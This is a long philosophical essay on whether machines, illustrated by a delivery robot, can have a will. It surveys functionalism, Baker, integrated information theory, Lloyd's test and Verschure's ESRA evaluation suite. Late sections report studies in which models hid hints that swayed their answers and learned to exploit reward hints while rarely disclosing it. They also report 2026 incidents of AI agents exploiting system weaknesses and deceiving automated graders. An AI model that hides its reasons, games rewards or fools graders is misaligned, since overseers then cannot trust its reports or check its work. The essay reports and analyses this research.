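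5. So controlling what one does doesn't require neurons.

The surgeon could replace every neuron at once, so the argument doesn't rely on each step being small. If it did, that would be a weakness, because someone can take a heap of sand apart one grain at a time without any single grain making an obvious difference. The argument does require the new parts to respond to one another as the neurons did. As with Putnam's rock, a recording of one day's signals wouldn't be enough, because the courier would then pedal up the hill even if a fallen tree blocked it.

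The first step assumes that a neuron contributes only the signals it sends in response to those it receives. Real neurons also grow new connections, respond to hormones, and compete for energy, as Dennett came to emphasise. The surgeon could build devices that did these things too, but each addition would make them more like cells and less like ordinary chips. Someone who thinks agency requires self-production can object that reproducing the signals isn't enough, because a device that doesn't make its own parts lacks what made the neuron part of an agent.

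The argument also assumes that a digital device could copy a neuron's signals. Aaronson thinks that whether a microchip could be functionally equivalent to a neuron depends on whether the brain has a "clean digital abstraction layer", a set of large-scale features that contain everything relevant to memory and thought and that work like a digital computation. Anything smaller would affect these features only as random noise with known probabilities. If brains have such a layer, a chip with a random-number generator could replace a neuron. If they don't, it might be impossible to measure everything that matters without changing it. Nobody yet knows whether brains have this layer, so a functionalist who assumes that the chip would work is assuming the answer to an open scientific question.

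This is less damaging than it sounds, because copying a particular courier is much harder than building something that controls its actions as well as she does. If the chips got her microscopic noise slightly wrong, she might take the hill on a day she would otherwise have taken the flat road, but she would still notice the fallen tree and turn back. People's brains change all the time, through tiredness, coffee and age, and most of these changes don't take away their free will. The argument therefore only needs devices that preserve how her reasons affect what she does, even if they don't reproduce every decision she would have made.

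A network of millions of chips is not one computer running a program. To connect the two, a functionalist can turn to Turing's broadcast, where he argued that a universal computer could imitate a brain as well as other digital machines. He guessed that this would take a computer at least a hundred times as large as the one then at Manchester. Turing admitted he was assuming that calculation could in principle predict a brain's behavior, and noted that the physicist Arthur Eddington had denied this because of quantum mechanics. But a computer that couldn't predict what a particular courier would do might still steer her body through traffic as sensibly as she would.

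This argument doesn't show that the delivery robot has a will, because its planner isn't organised anything like the courier's brain. But it does make it much harder to say that digital hardware *prevents* a machine from controlling what it does. Control consists in how actions depend on beliefs, goals and circumstances, and the replacement parts preserve those connections if they work as described. We don't know whether they would also preserve the courier's experience. The strain of the climb might feel the same as the surgeon worked, or it might fade while she went on pedalling and complaining about the hill.

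## Does a will require consciousness?

If the courier's experience faded while the surgeon replaced her neurons, she would still brake for the fallen tree and plan her way home. Some people would say she was still deciding, and others that nobody was left to decide. The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker would deny a will to anything that can't think of itself as "I", while Tononi and his colleagues would deny one to anything without experience.

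### Thoughts that begin with "I"

Baker (1981), in *Why Computers Can't Act*, argues as follows:

1. An agent must be able to form intentions.
2. Forming intentions requires an irreducible first-person perspective.
3. Machines have no such perspective.
4. So machines are not agents.

Baker treats the link between agents and intentions as a matter of definition. She explains the first-person perspective with a story about J. Johnson, a multimillionaire who is abducted, loses his memory after a blow to the head, and ends up scraping a living on a sheep farm in Vermont. There he reads in the newspaper that the millionaire J. Johnson is missing. He believes that J. Johnson is rich, but not that he himself is. Then he wins the Vermont lottery, and the paper reports that J. Johnson's empire has collapsed. Now he believes that he is rich and that J. Johnson isn't.

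Believing "I am rich" is different from believing that a person with a certain name is rich, even if the name is one's own. The same is true of descriptions. Oedipus ordered a search for the killer of Laius without realising that he was the killer.

Baker thinks every intention involves an "I"-thought of this kind. Following the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda, she holds that to intend something is to endorse a thought of the form "I shall do A". If Jones intends to go home, he must think of the person going home as himself, not just as someone who happens to be Jones. He also can't believe that his future is fixed regardless of what he intends. The delivery robot's planner meets something like this last requirement, since it treats both roads as open until it has compared them.

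But Baker thinks computers have no "I"-thoughts. A program can print the word "I", but only as another name for the machine. She imagines a computer, Q, that answers questions about itself and about another computer, R. Q answers correctly when it uses names, but when an answer should begin with "I", it replies as if it were R. A self-conscious person can't make this mistake. Smith, for example, may mistake a mild heart attack for heartburn, but she can't be wrong about whose pain it is.

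Baker also argues that nobody could program a computer to have "I"-thoughts, because no set of rules leads from facts about a person to the thought "that's me". She concludes that a computer can never have "a will of its own", and that it therefore can't lie, make promises or be malevolent.

### A robot that has forgotten its number

The delivery robot could easily be in J. Johnson's position. Suppose it is number 7 in the fleet, but a fault has wiped the number from its memory. The depot broadcasts that robot 7 has 15 per cent charge. The robot stores the message and perhaps expects robot 7 to be late, but it doesn't change its own route. When its own battery sensor reads 15 per cent, it takes the flat road.

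"The robot believes that robot 7 is low on charge" and "the robot believes that it is itself low on charge" describe different states. Baker says we never need this distinction to describe a computer, but here we need it to predict which way the robot will turn. She could object that the robot doesn't really believe anything, but she has already allowed, for the sake of argument, that computers have thoughts in the weak sense of internal states with content.

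The example of computer Q shows only that a machine can misuse a word. Toddlers sometimes say "you" when they mean "I", but they still put biscuits in their own mouths. Similarly, the robot's sensor reading affects its own wheels whichever pronoun the robot prints.

Baker's argument about programming assumes that a computer would have to infer that a thought was about itself. But she also says that people don't acquire the first-person perspective by inference, because any such inference would need earlier "I"-thoughts as premises. If people can have it without inferring it, perhaps machines can too. An engineer can connect a robot's battery sensor directly to its planner, so the robot never has to infer whose battery it is.

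The evidence from language models is harder to interpret, because they learned to use "I" from text that people wrote. Daily Nous' *AI Development and Consciousness* (2025) quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who said that the company's Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes seemed to be "acting as though it is aware that it is a tool". Baker would reply that printing "I" is no better evidence that a machine has a first-person perspective than printing "pain" is evidence that it has feelings. That objection is fair when the evidence consists only of words. A more informative test would be to give an agent an unlabelled log of its own mistakes and see whether it changes its behaviour only after discovering that the log is its own.

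Researchers have also built agents that represent aspects of themselves. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) describes an experiment that compared how an agent controlled its visual attention with and without a model of that attention. In other work, researchers looked for representations of an agent's own place in the world, which the paper counts as possible precursors of a self-model, not as a full self-model or as consciousness.

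It is also doubtful that every intention needs an "I"-thought. Robot 7's plan to take the flat road moves robot 7's wheels because the plan is stored in robot 7, so it needn't mention whose wheels they are. Baker accepts that dogs act intentionally, although she thinks they can't form the thoughts that full agency requires. If a dog that digs up a bone has no will in her sense, then her sense is demanding, and a machine could fail to meet it while having as much of a will as a dog.

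Baker doesn't require an agent to feel anything. She defines "I"-thoughts by their content, not by what it is like to have them, and she says that something could be conscious without being self-conscious. Even if she is right that a will requires "I"-thoughts, showing that a will requires experience would take a further argument.

### Existing for oneself

*Only what exists can cause* (Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues, 2022) does offer such an argument. It relies on integrated information theory, which starts from features that every experience is supposed to have. For example, an experience exists for the one who has it, and it is a single whole. Someone looking round a bedroom has one experience of the room, rather than separate experiences of its left and right sides. According to the theory, a conscious physical system must have corresponding features. It must affect itself, and must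 do so as a whole, in a way that its parts would not if they were separate.

To measure how far a system has causal power over itself as a whole, a researcher would consider every way of dividing it and find the division that least changes that power. The size of that change is the system's integrated information, written φ. If some division changes nothing, φ is 0 and the system is only a collection of parts. According to integrated information theory, where several possible systems overlap, only the one with the highest φ exists for itself, and everything else, including rocks, cars and human bodies, exists only from the point of view of a conscious observer.

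The argument against free will in computers is then roughly this:

1. Only what exists for itself can, properly speaking, cause anything.
2. A conventional computer, taken as a whole, has a φ of 0, so it doesn't exist for itself.
3. So a conventional computer doesn't properly cause anything, including its own apparent actions.
4. Free will requires causing one's own actions, so a conventional computer has no free will.

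Tononi and colleagues think people do have free will, because a large part of the human cortex probably forms a single system with a very high φ. Kim worried that if neurons cause our actions, our decisions don't cause anything. Tononi and colleagues reply that when a person consciously decides, the decision exists and causes the action, while the neurons don't exist as separate things.

Tononi and colleagues don't think consciousness is sufficient for free will. In their view, a person must also be able to imagine alternatives, weigh reasons, decide, and control what happens next. Someone driving along a deserted highway, absorbed in music, is conscious and in control of the car, but the question of freedom doesn't arise until she wonders whether to turn left for home or right for a snack. They call this a "fork in the mind", and it doesn't require more than one physically possible future.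 They think a free choice can be completely predictable, so they don't object to the robot on the ground that its planner is deterministic.

### The same behaviour from different wiring

Tononi and colleagues compare two very small systems to show why the program makes no difference, drawing on *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024). One has four logic gates, connected so that they form a single system with a φ above 0. The other is a simple computer with 117 gates, which can simulate the four-gate system and do everything it does. But the computer as a whole has a φ of 0. Parts of it, such as its clock and memory registers, have some integrated information, but their causal structure would be the same whatever system the computer was simulating.

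The same would apply to a much larger computer. According to *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the theory denies consciousness to a computer even if it runs a perfect simulation of a human brain. So no software update could give the delivery robot free will.

New hardware might give a computer free will. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) explains that the theory would count a silicon brain as conscious if its physical parts affected one another much as the parts of a human brain do. Tononi and colleagues limit their conclusion to digital computers "as currently built", and leave aside fully neuromorphic computers, whose circuits imitate networks of neurons. If two robots behaved identically in every situation, but one had an ordinary processor and the other had brain-like circuits, the theory implies that the first would have no free will and the second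 might. The argument therefore depends on the hardware's physical structure, not on whether it is made of carbon or silicon.

Its most questionable claim is that only what exists for itself can cause anything. Tononi and colleagues discuss a rock that rolls down a hill and crashes into an empty car. They accept that causal analysis would identify the rock as the cause, and they don't want us to stop saying so, but they call it an "extrinsic" cause because neither the rock nor the car exists for itself. The robot's low charge could be a cause in the same sense, since the robot would have climbed the hill if its charge had not been low. If being an extrinsic cause is enough for control, the robot can control its route without being conscious.

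Tononi and colleagues want free will to involve something more than this. They reason that our own experience is the only thing whose existence we can't doubt, while we merely infer the existence of everything else. But being certain of something doesn't make it more real. Someone with a toothache may be more certain of the pain than of the cavity behind it, but the cavity is just as real, and her dentist will regard it as the cause.

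They also object to List's account, which they describe as basing free will on choices that the agent can't predict. They say that ignorance of what one will do can only provide an illusion of freedom. That objection would be strong if List relied on unpredictability, but his argument relies on whether we need to refer to choices to explain what the agent does.

### Can anyone test the theory?

Some facts about the brain fit integrated information theory well. The cerebellum has many more neurons than the cortex, yet people can lose it without any direct effect on their consciousness. According to the theory, this is because signals in the cerebellum mostly travel in one direction through separate modules, so it has little integration. Clinical studies have also found that parts of the cortex affect one another less effectively when people lose consciousness.

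The best-known criticism is the unfolding argument, which Adrien Doerig and colleagues published in 2019. It goes roughly like this:

1. Take a network in which signals travel in loops, as they do in the cortex.
2. For any limited period, one could in principle replace it with a much larger network in which signals only travel forwards, using separate components for each moment of the original's activity.
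3. The two networks would respond to every input in the same way, including the question "Are you conscious?"
4. Integrated information theory implies that the first network could be conscious but the second could not.
5. So nothing that either network did or said could show whether the theory was right about the difference between them.

*Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) concludes that we can't test the theory's predictions directly, because the physical process it identifies with consciousness needn't correspond to any particular behaviour.

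Defenders can reply that each of us knows we are conscious, so we should test the theory on ourselves and then apply it to other systems. Tononi and colleagues suggest comparing four hand movements. The first is a reflex, and the second results from magnetic stimulation of the brain. In the third, a person moves when they feel the urge, and in the fourth, they move after deciding which charity should receive a donation. The theory predicts that only the last two begin in the conscious part of the brain, and that the decision about the donation involves a larger causal structure.

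Such a result would be evidence for the theory, but another theory that links consciousness to deliberation could make a similar prediction without implying anything about computer wiring. The unfolding argument is still debated. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) cites replies to it, as well as a paper that claims first-person experience can't save theories of this type.

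The argument raises another difficulty for the theory's account of free will. It may be reasonable to think that two systems could behave alike in every possible situation while only one felt anything. It is much stranger to think that only one could *control* what it did, because control seems to consist in what a system does in different situations.

### If consciousness needs life

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth asks whether AI could be conscious as well as intelligent. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* describes biological naturalism as the view that consciousness requires an organic, living substrate. If this view is correct, a conscious artificial system would have to be very different from present AI. Integrated information theory is less strict and would allow a silicon brain to be conscious.

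Biological naturalism is a view about experience. If it is correct, the delivery robot feels nothing when its battery runs low, but it may still be able to choose the flat road. Seth's view implies that the robot has no will only if a will requires experience, so a person could agree with Seth about consciousness and with List about free will. Jaeger's argument doesn't need that premise, because he claims that agency itself depends on living organisation.

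### Choosing without feeling

List separates will from consciousness partly because we describe them from different points of view. Consciousness is a first-person matter, while an observer can describe an agent's goals, options and control from outside. His examples of one without the other are a philosophical zombie, which behaves exactly like a person but experiences nothing, and a passive "experience machine", which has experiences but never chooses anything.

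Dennett thought that the idea of a zombie, a being that does everything a person does but has no experience, made no sense. If he was right, an unconscious machine couldn't do everything a conscious agent does, because any machine that acquired all of a person's capacities would be conscious. Whether or not he was right, the zombie example gives no reason to think that a machine couldn't have a will.

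Some philosophers think that having beliefs and desires requires consciousness. List accepts that if they are right, free will as he defines it requires consciousness too. He prefers "thin" definitions that don't assume this from the start, so people who believe free will requires consciousness have to argue for it.

Sleepwalkers can walk through a house and open doors but don't seem to exercise free will, perhaps because they aren't properly conscious. But they are also bad at weighing reasons, noticing what has changed and remembering their plans. Since people usually lose these abilities together with full consciousness, sleepwalking doesn't show which loss matters. A driver absorbed in music can steer competently while her attention is elsewhere, which suggests that people can keep some of these abilities without being fully conscious of what they're doing.

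Two researchers at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran think List's definition is too thin. In *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, they accept his conditions as necessary but not as sufficient, and distinguish three levels:

| Level | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Functional autonomy | Pursuing fixed goals flexibly, without a human directing each step |
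| Strong free will | Being able to revise one's ultimate goals in the light of one's values |
| Moral responsibility | Sensitivity to norms and being able to reflect on reasons |

They place all current AI systems at the first level. They think strong free will requires consciousness and emotions such as guilt, pride and regret, because nothing can care about its values without feeling. They call these emotions "Strawsonian" after the philosopher P. F. Strawson, who argued that such attitudes are central to how people hold one another responsible.

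The distinction between pursuing a goal and revising it is useful, and the robot with a fixed delivery target clearly does only the first. But it is less clear that revising a goal requires feeling. A robot that gives less weight to punctuality because it has been passing too close to pedestrians might also apologise and avoid similar risks. The internal state that causes this behaviour would do much of what guilt does in a person. According to the critique, the robot still wouldn't *care* about pedestrians, because it feels nothing. That is true if caring includes feeling by definition, but then we need a separate reason to think that a system can't revise its goals without caring in this sense.

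The critique also says that List treats high-level states as convenient summaries that don't cause anything. This misreads him, since his condition of causal control requires an agent's intentional states to be the difference-making causes of its actions.

Its practical worry is that developers will avoid blame by saying the system made the decision. That is a real danger, but we can hold a company responsible for what its robot does without denying that the robot had a choice, just as we can hold a company responsible when its human courier carelessly knocks someone over.

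### What people say about machines

The Sharif critique also appeals to experiments on how people use the idea of free will. It reports that Joshua Shepherd found in 2015 that people attribute free will to robots only if they assume the robots are conscious. It also cites a 2019 finding by Eddy Nahmias and colleagues that whether people think a robot has emotions such as guilt, pride and regret helps explain whether they think it has free will. The critique gives no figures for either finding, so it doesn't show how strong the connections were.

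Astobiza (2023), in *Do people believe that machines have minds and free will?*, asked 25 people in Spain about John, a man in the driver's seat of an autonomous car. In one version, John isn't touching the steering wheel, and the question is whether the car acted freely. In the other, he is touching it, and the question is whether he acted freely. Participants attributed free will more to John than to the car (reported p < 0.002). Chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference.

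The study doesn't show that feeling explains the difference. Astobiza asked whether Sophia, a humanoid robot, felt fear, stress or satisfaction, but didn't ask this about the car. People may have denied that the car acted freely because they thought it felt nothing, or because they thought it was only following a program. The sample was also tiny, and Astobiza gives a margin of error of 20 per cent.

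In *It's the Computer's Fault*, Friedman and Millett (1995) interviewed 29 male computer science students in California. Of these, 79 per cent said computers could make decisions, but only 45 per cent said they could have intentions. Among those who denied that computers have intentions, 36 per cent mentioned that computers are deterministic, 14 per cent mentioned emotions, 7 per cent consciousness and 7 per cent the soul. The rest gave no developed reason. In a group this small, 7 per cent is about one student, but the answers suggest that people can deny a machine a will without considering whether it has feelings.

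If people generally tie free will to consciousness, their views on machine free will may change with their views on machine consciousness. Anthis and colleagues (2024) report that one in five American adults in a nationally representative 2023 survey believed some AI systems were already sentient. The University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* (2024) describes a study in which two-thirds of people thought tools like ChatGPT had some degree of consciousness. The difference may partly reflect the questions, since it is easier to grant something "some degree" of consciousness than to call it sentient. The reported results don't cover free will, so we can't tell whether the people who thought AI was conscious also thought it could choose.

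Even a large, careful survey of people's views couldn't show that a will requires consciousness. Almost everything people recognise as making choices is a human or another animal, and people presumably think most of these have feelings. They may therefore treat feeling as a sign of free will even if free will doesn't require it, just as someone who had seen only white swans might think swans had to be white.

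But List can't ignore such surveys completely, because he says his definition is meant to capture our commonsense understanding of free will. If better studies showed that most people call a choice free only if the chooser can feel, he might need another name for what he is describing, though the robot could still compare the two roads and take the one that suited its goals.

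## What evidence could settle the question?

Suppose List, Jaeger and Tononi spent a year watching the delivery robot, with full access to its code, its logs and every voltage in its processor. They would soon agree on how often it took the flat road, whether its low charge made the difference, and whether it changed its route after the city resurfaced the hill. They would probably still disagree about whether it had a will, and another year of logs wouldn't help, because they disagree about which facts matter. List would ask whether choices best explain what the robot does, Jaeger whether it makes its own parts, and Tononi whether its processor exists for itself.

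### Facts and definitions

One way to tell whether evidence could settle a dispute is to imagine that both sides knew everything a robot does and how it does it. If they would then agree, more evidence could settle the dispute. If they would still disagree, they disagree at least partly about what "will" or "agency" should mean.

Many claims about machines combine a factual point with a definition. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, argue that current AI systems lack genuine agency, partly because they work within rigid, pre-programmed objectives and so don't show true goal-directed behaviour. Researchers can test how rigid a system's objectives are, for instance by checking whether it ever revises one. But if a system flexibly pursued a goal from its training for years, no experiment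 could show whether its behaviour was truly goal-directed, because that would depend on how the term is defined.

Choosing a definition needn't be arbitrary. For most of history, a person's heart and brain stopped working at nearly the same time, so doctors seldom had to say which failure counted as death. Ventilators then kept hearts beating in patients whose brains had permanently stopped working, and in 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed treating such patients as dead. Doctors would hardly have accepted this definition if the patients had sometimes recovered, though no scan could prove it was the right one. Machines raise a similar problem for the will. In people, making choices goes together with being alive, having feelings and needing food, so nobody had to say which of these a will requires. A robot may be able to make choices without being alive, having feelings or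 needing food.

Whether the robot feels anything as it climbs the hill is a factual question that doesn't depend on how we define "will", but observation may never answer it. According to PSM7's *Ми можемо ніколи не дізнатися, чи є штучний інтелект свідомим*, the Cambridge philosopher Tom McClelland thinks agnosticism is the only justified position on consciousness in AI, and that this may never change. He argues that it goes beyond the evidence to claim either that the right software would be conscious or that consciousness is purely biological. If he is right, anyone who defines a will as requiring consciousness may never know which machines have one, though that wouldn't show that the definition is wrong.

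### Lloyd's test

The physicist Seth Lloyd proposed a test that a system can give itself. In Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, there are four questions, which amount to these:

1. Am I a decider?
2. Do I reach my decisions by recursive reasoning, in which the result of one step feeds into the next?
3. Can I model and simulate, at least partly, my own behaviour and that of other deciders?
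4. Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

A system passes if the answers to the first three questions are yes and the answer to the fourth is no. A thermostat wouldn't pass, because it doesn't model itself or anything else. The delivery robot might pass if it could simulate its own behaviour and that of the other robots in the fleet.

The fourth question depends on a version of Turing's proof about which programs eventually stop. Applied to the robot, the argument goes like this:

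1. Suppose there were a program, P, that could always predict which road a robot would choose, given the robot's code and its sensor readings.
2. An engineer could then build a contrary robot that runs P on its own code and readings, and takes whichever road P says it won't.
3. If P says "flat road", the robot goes over the hill. If P says "hill", it takes the flat road.
4. P is therefore wrong about this robot, so no program can predict every robot's decisions.

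The dispatcher can still usually predict what a particular robot will do, and an ordinary planner doesn't contain a copy of P. But Lloyd also draws on results about how long computations take, which imply that no general shortcut exists for finding out what a decider will do. If the robot simulated its whole planner to find out its decision, it would learn the answer only by, in effect, making the decision.

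Lloyd thinks this is why we have the impression of being free, even if our decisions are deterministic. He doesn't rely on quantum mechanics, which he thinks would add only randomness to our decisions. He concludes only that a decision-maker who passes the test will *tend to believe* that it has free will, whether or not the world is deterministic.

Tononi and colleagues object to List that not knowing what one will do gives only an illusion of freedom. This objection therefore has more force here. A system could pass Lloyd's test and be wrong to think itself free. If we have only the system's answers, passing isn't even good evidence that it believes it is free, because anyone could write a program that prints "yes, yes, yes, no". We would have to check whether the system models itself and has any beliefs about its freedom. Passing also doesn't show that the system feels free. Vice's *your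 smartphone has free will* quotes Lloyd as saying that something with free will "need not be conscious in any human sense of the word".

### Do models give their real reasons?

A delivery robot that used a language model might write that it took the flat road because the hill would have drained its battery. This statement would be valuable evidence if the reasons a model states were generally the ones that produced its decision.

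In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. If a model switched to A when it saw the hint, the hint had probably caused the switch. The researchers then checked whether the model had mentioned using the hint in the reasoning it wrote before answering. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent.

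Researchers trained a model in six settings where it could earn rewards by following hints to wrong answers. It learned to do this in more than 99 per cent of cases, but in five of the six settings it disclosed this less than 2 per cent of the time.

These models are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. A model that didn't mention the hint may also have used the reasons it gave. But the experiment shows that a plausible explanation can omit something that affected the answer.

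Researchers can also compare a model's explanation of its answer with the computation that produced it. Jack Lindsey and colleagues did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, also published in 2025. When the model added 36 and 59, one part of the computation estimated the sum while another determined its last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1.

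The same researchers found evidence of planning. Before the model began the second line of a rhyming couplet, it represented a possible last word for that line. In one case the word was "rabbit", to rhyme with "grab it". When the researchers suppressed this representation, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. The representation therefore functioned partly as an intention, because it was present in advance and helped determine what the model wrote. So a model can have real plans and still give a false account of how it does arithmetic.

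People also misreport their reasons. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly preferred the pair on the far right. None of them mentioned its position when explaining the choice. If inaccurate explanations ruled out having a will, humans would not have one either. But such explanations are a good reason not to rely mainly on a system's reports about itself.

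### Six capacities

The neuroscientist Paul Verschure wants to test the mechanism behind a decision instead. *The six capacities of responsible autonomy* (Verschure, 2026) treats free will as a matter of degree and argues that it requires six capacities. The Brighter Side's *Free will is not an illusion* illustrates them with the example of someone who finds a wallet on the pavement when late for work. The table adds Verschure's assessment of current AI.

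| Capacity | In the person who finds the wallet | In current AI, according to Verschure |
|---|---|---|
| Active decoupling | Pictures the absent owner discovering the loss | Shallow, because training fixes the representations it works with |
| Endogenous drive | Has needs and priorities, such as getting to work on time | Absent, because people supply its objectives |
| Leeway | Considers looking for identification, taking the wallet to a shop or leaving it | Absent, because it draws alternatives at random from patterns in human data |
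| Normative self-governance | Lets respect for other people's property affect the decision | Absent, because training imposes norms that it can't revise |
| Diachronic integrity | Connects the choice to lasting commitments | Approximated by longer memory, without real commitment |
| Experiential ownership | Registers the action as one that they started and controlled | Absent, because it doesn't compare its intentions and their results with a model of itself |

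Verschure calls this assessment a diagnosis, not a benchmark result. It depends partly on his definitions. For example, he doesn't count conformity to norms as self-governance if the norms came from training and the system can't revise them. Researchers could test whether a system revises its norms, but not whether a norm it learned from people must be revisable to count as its own.

### Changing the mechanism

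In a companion paper, *The architecture of Responsible Autonomy in biological and artificial systems* (2026), Verschure proposes the Evaluation Suite for Responsible Autonomy, or ESRA. Its basic procedure is as follows:

1. Assume that the system has neither autonomy nor responsibility unless the evidence shows otherwise.
2. Choose a capacity, and identify the internal state that is supposed to produce it.
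3. Predict what will happen if that state changes and everything else stays the same.
4. Change the state, and see whether the system's decisions change as predicted. Where necessary, compare the result with a sham intervention that leaves the state alone.
5. Classify the capacity as supported, refuted or "not identified", which means that the testers couldn't observe the state well enough to tell.

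Someone could use this approach to test the delivery robot for active decoupling. Verschure thinks an agent should keep track of how far it can trust its own model of the world, and follow its plans only while that trust is high enough. In simplified form, he describes changes in trust as

μ<sub>new</sub> = μ + w(m − μ),

where μ is the agent's present trust, m is the level that its recent success would justify, and w determines how quickly trust moves towards m. He makes w larger when trust is falling than when it is rising, because relying on a bad model can be fatal, while doubting a good one only costs time.

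In an example with invented numbers, the robot follows its plan only while μ is at least 0.7, and w is 0.5 when trust falls and 0.1 when it rises. The robot starts with μ at 0.9. It then runs into a wall that isn't on its map, and m drops to 0.3. In a single step μ falls to 0.6, so the robot stops following its plan and only reacts to what its sensors detect. If the map then proves accurate again and m returns to 0.9, μ takes four steps to rise above 0.7.

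An experimenter could lower μ directly while the map was still accurate. If the robot then abandoned its plan, that would be evidence that μ controls whether the robot follows plans. If μ changed only after the robot had abandoned its plan, μ would record the robot's behaviour rather than cause it.

The test for endogenous drive is meant to separate needs from rewards. Suppose the robot earns points for plugging itself in. An experimenter could fill its battery while leaving the points available. If the robot kept returning to the charger, it would be pursuing the points and not the charge, and Verschure would say it had failed. A robot that responded only to its battery level would do better on this part of the test, although an engineer would have supplied that need too.

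A system can also fail by having too much of a capacity. Verschure compares a system to a psychopath if it gives almost no weight to what others need or expect, and to a sycophant if it gives weight to nothing else. To pass the whole suite, a system must show all six capacities within suitable limits, and a high score on one can't make up for failing another.

ESRA is more informative than a conversation because it can distinguish systems that give the same answers for different reasons. The Brighter Side gives the example of a system that always follows a rule, either because it weighs the rule against other priorities or because a filter blocks any output that breaks it. Changing the relevant process could reveal which. Such experiments need careful controls because disrupting a part can affect attention or learning as well as the capacity under test. Removing the robot's camera would reduce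 the number of routes it considered, but that wouldn't show that the camera generates the routes.

Testers also need access to the system's internal states. If a company doesn't provide it, they can only vary the situation, for example by creating a conflict between two goals, and draw weaker conclusions from the system's behavior. Verschure says a result of "not identified" is neither a pass nor a refutation.

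Verschure considers the objection that ESRA only measures how well a system fits his own theory. He replies that the six capacities come from recurring themes in the literature on free will, and that the test looks for whatever mechanism a system's own designers say it has. This is a good answer to the worry that the test favours one kind of machinery, but it doesn't help with disagreements about which capacities free will requires. List doesn't require an agent to have bodily needs, so a machine that failed on drive could still have free will by his definition. Verschure also accepts that an agent whose values came from indoctrination could pass, since ESRA doesn't test how an agent acquired its capacities. A full pass therefore wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks manipulation undermines free will.

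### A first verdict on two incidents

Verschure applied ESRA to incidents in mid-2026 in which AI agents exploited weaknesses in computer systems. RBC-Ukraine reports two such incidents and says the agents failed at least three of the six criteria because their goals and rules came from outside and people could change or override them. In the paper, Verschure judges the agents deficient in endogenous drive, normative self-governance and experiential ownership, and classifies the other three capacities as "not identified". He concludes that the agents were acting as proxies for human agency.

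He gives several reasons not to treat the incidents as the emergence of an independent will. The harm was possible only because of an open channel the designers didn't know about. The agents were more than a hundred times less likely to behave this way in the software setup used for the released product. When they were deceptive, they were trying to fool automated graders, not the people overseeing them.

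These facts are evidence against the idea that machines develop a general wish to escape human control, but they are weaker evidence that the agents had no goals at all. People with goals also need opportunities to act on them, and they behave differently when their circumstances change. Deceiving a grader may even be evidence of a goal, since it can earn a better score.

Verschure also goes too far in saying that the incidents confirm the starting assumption that the agents had no autonomy. Failing to find evidence against an assumption doesn't confirm it, particularly when three of the six results were "not identified". He says the developers had declared no control variable for anyone to perturb. If so, the negative verdicts on the other three capacities can't come from the kind of intervention that makes ESRA valuable. They seem to depend largely on what he already believed about where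 the agents' goals and norms came from.

Verschure says that no system has been through the full suite of tests, and that nobody has yet built the complete architecture he describes. More than 370 studies have drawn on his wider research programme, including work on robots and stroke recovery, but they don't show that ESRA can identify free will in a machine.

Verschure makes a prediction that could be proved wrong. A project called ADA-Collab will build an agent with needs and norms that it acquires through experience, and compare it with one that follows rules people have supplied. He expects the rule-following agent to behave just as well in simple tasks but to fail on drive, leeway and ownership, and to fall further behind as social situations become more complex. He says his theory is wrong if the rule-following agent fails on none of the six capacities or on all of them.

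### What would count for and against each view

López-Díaz and Gershenson object to theories that attribute agency to something without specifying what evidence could support or refute the claim. Few positions on whether machines can have wills fully meet this standard, because each combines predictions with a definition.

If the delivery robot turned out to follow one simple rule, functionalists could say that it wasn't an agent and keep their theory. Evidence would count against functionalism's usefulness for computers only if digital systems kept failing to play the roles of beliefs, desires and intentions, however people designed them. Formal tests of agency and ESRA can help determine which systems play those roles, but not whether playing them is enough for agency.

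The other views face similar limits. Jaeger predicts that no language model will ever set its own goals, but this can be proved wrong only if there is something a model could do that he would count as setting a goal. Aaronson lists ways his picture of the brain could be refuted, but the list does not cover what a free choice requires.

The table sets out findings that would make each view more or less plausible, and the question that would remain.

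| Position | Finding that would support it | Finding that would count against it | What no finding could decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionalist | Changing a machine's belief-like and goal-like states alters its choices as predicted, across many new situations | Digital systems persistently fail to play these roles, however people design them | Whether playing the roles is enough for a will |
| Organisation-based | Machines adapt and form new aims only when they maintain themselves, and stop when that ability is removed | A machine that makes none of its own parts forms new aims and pursues them for years | Whether an aim must be tied to a system's own survival to count as a goal |
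| Physics-based | Human control depends on a physical process that digital hardware can't reproduce | Digital replacements for neurons preserve a person's control over what they do | Whether a free choice must be undetermined or impossible to copy |
| Consciousness-based | People lose the ability to weigh reasons whenever they lose awareness, even if the rest of the brain works normally | People weigh reasons and carry out new plans without any awareness of doing so | Whether a choice that nobody feels is still a choice |
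| Source-of-goals | Machines always return to the goals that people gave them and never revise them for reasons of their own | A machine revises a goal it was given, for reasons that nobody supplied for that purpose, and keeps to the new one under pressure | Whether a goal can be one's own if its history leads back to someone else |
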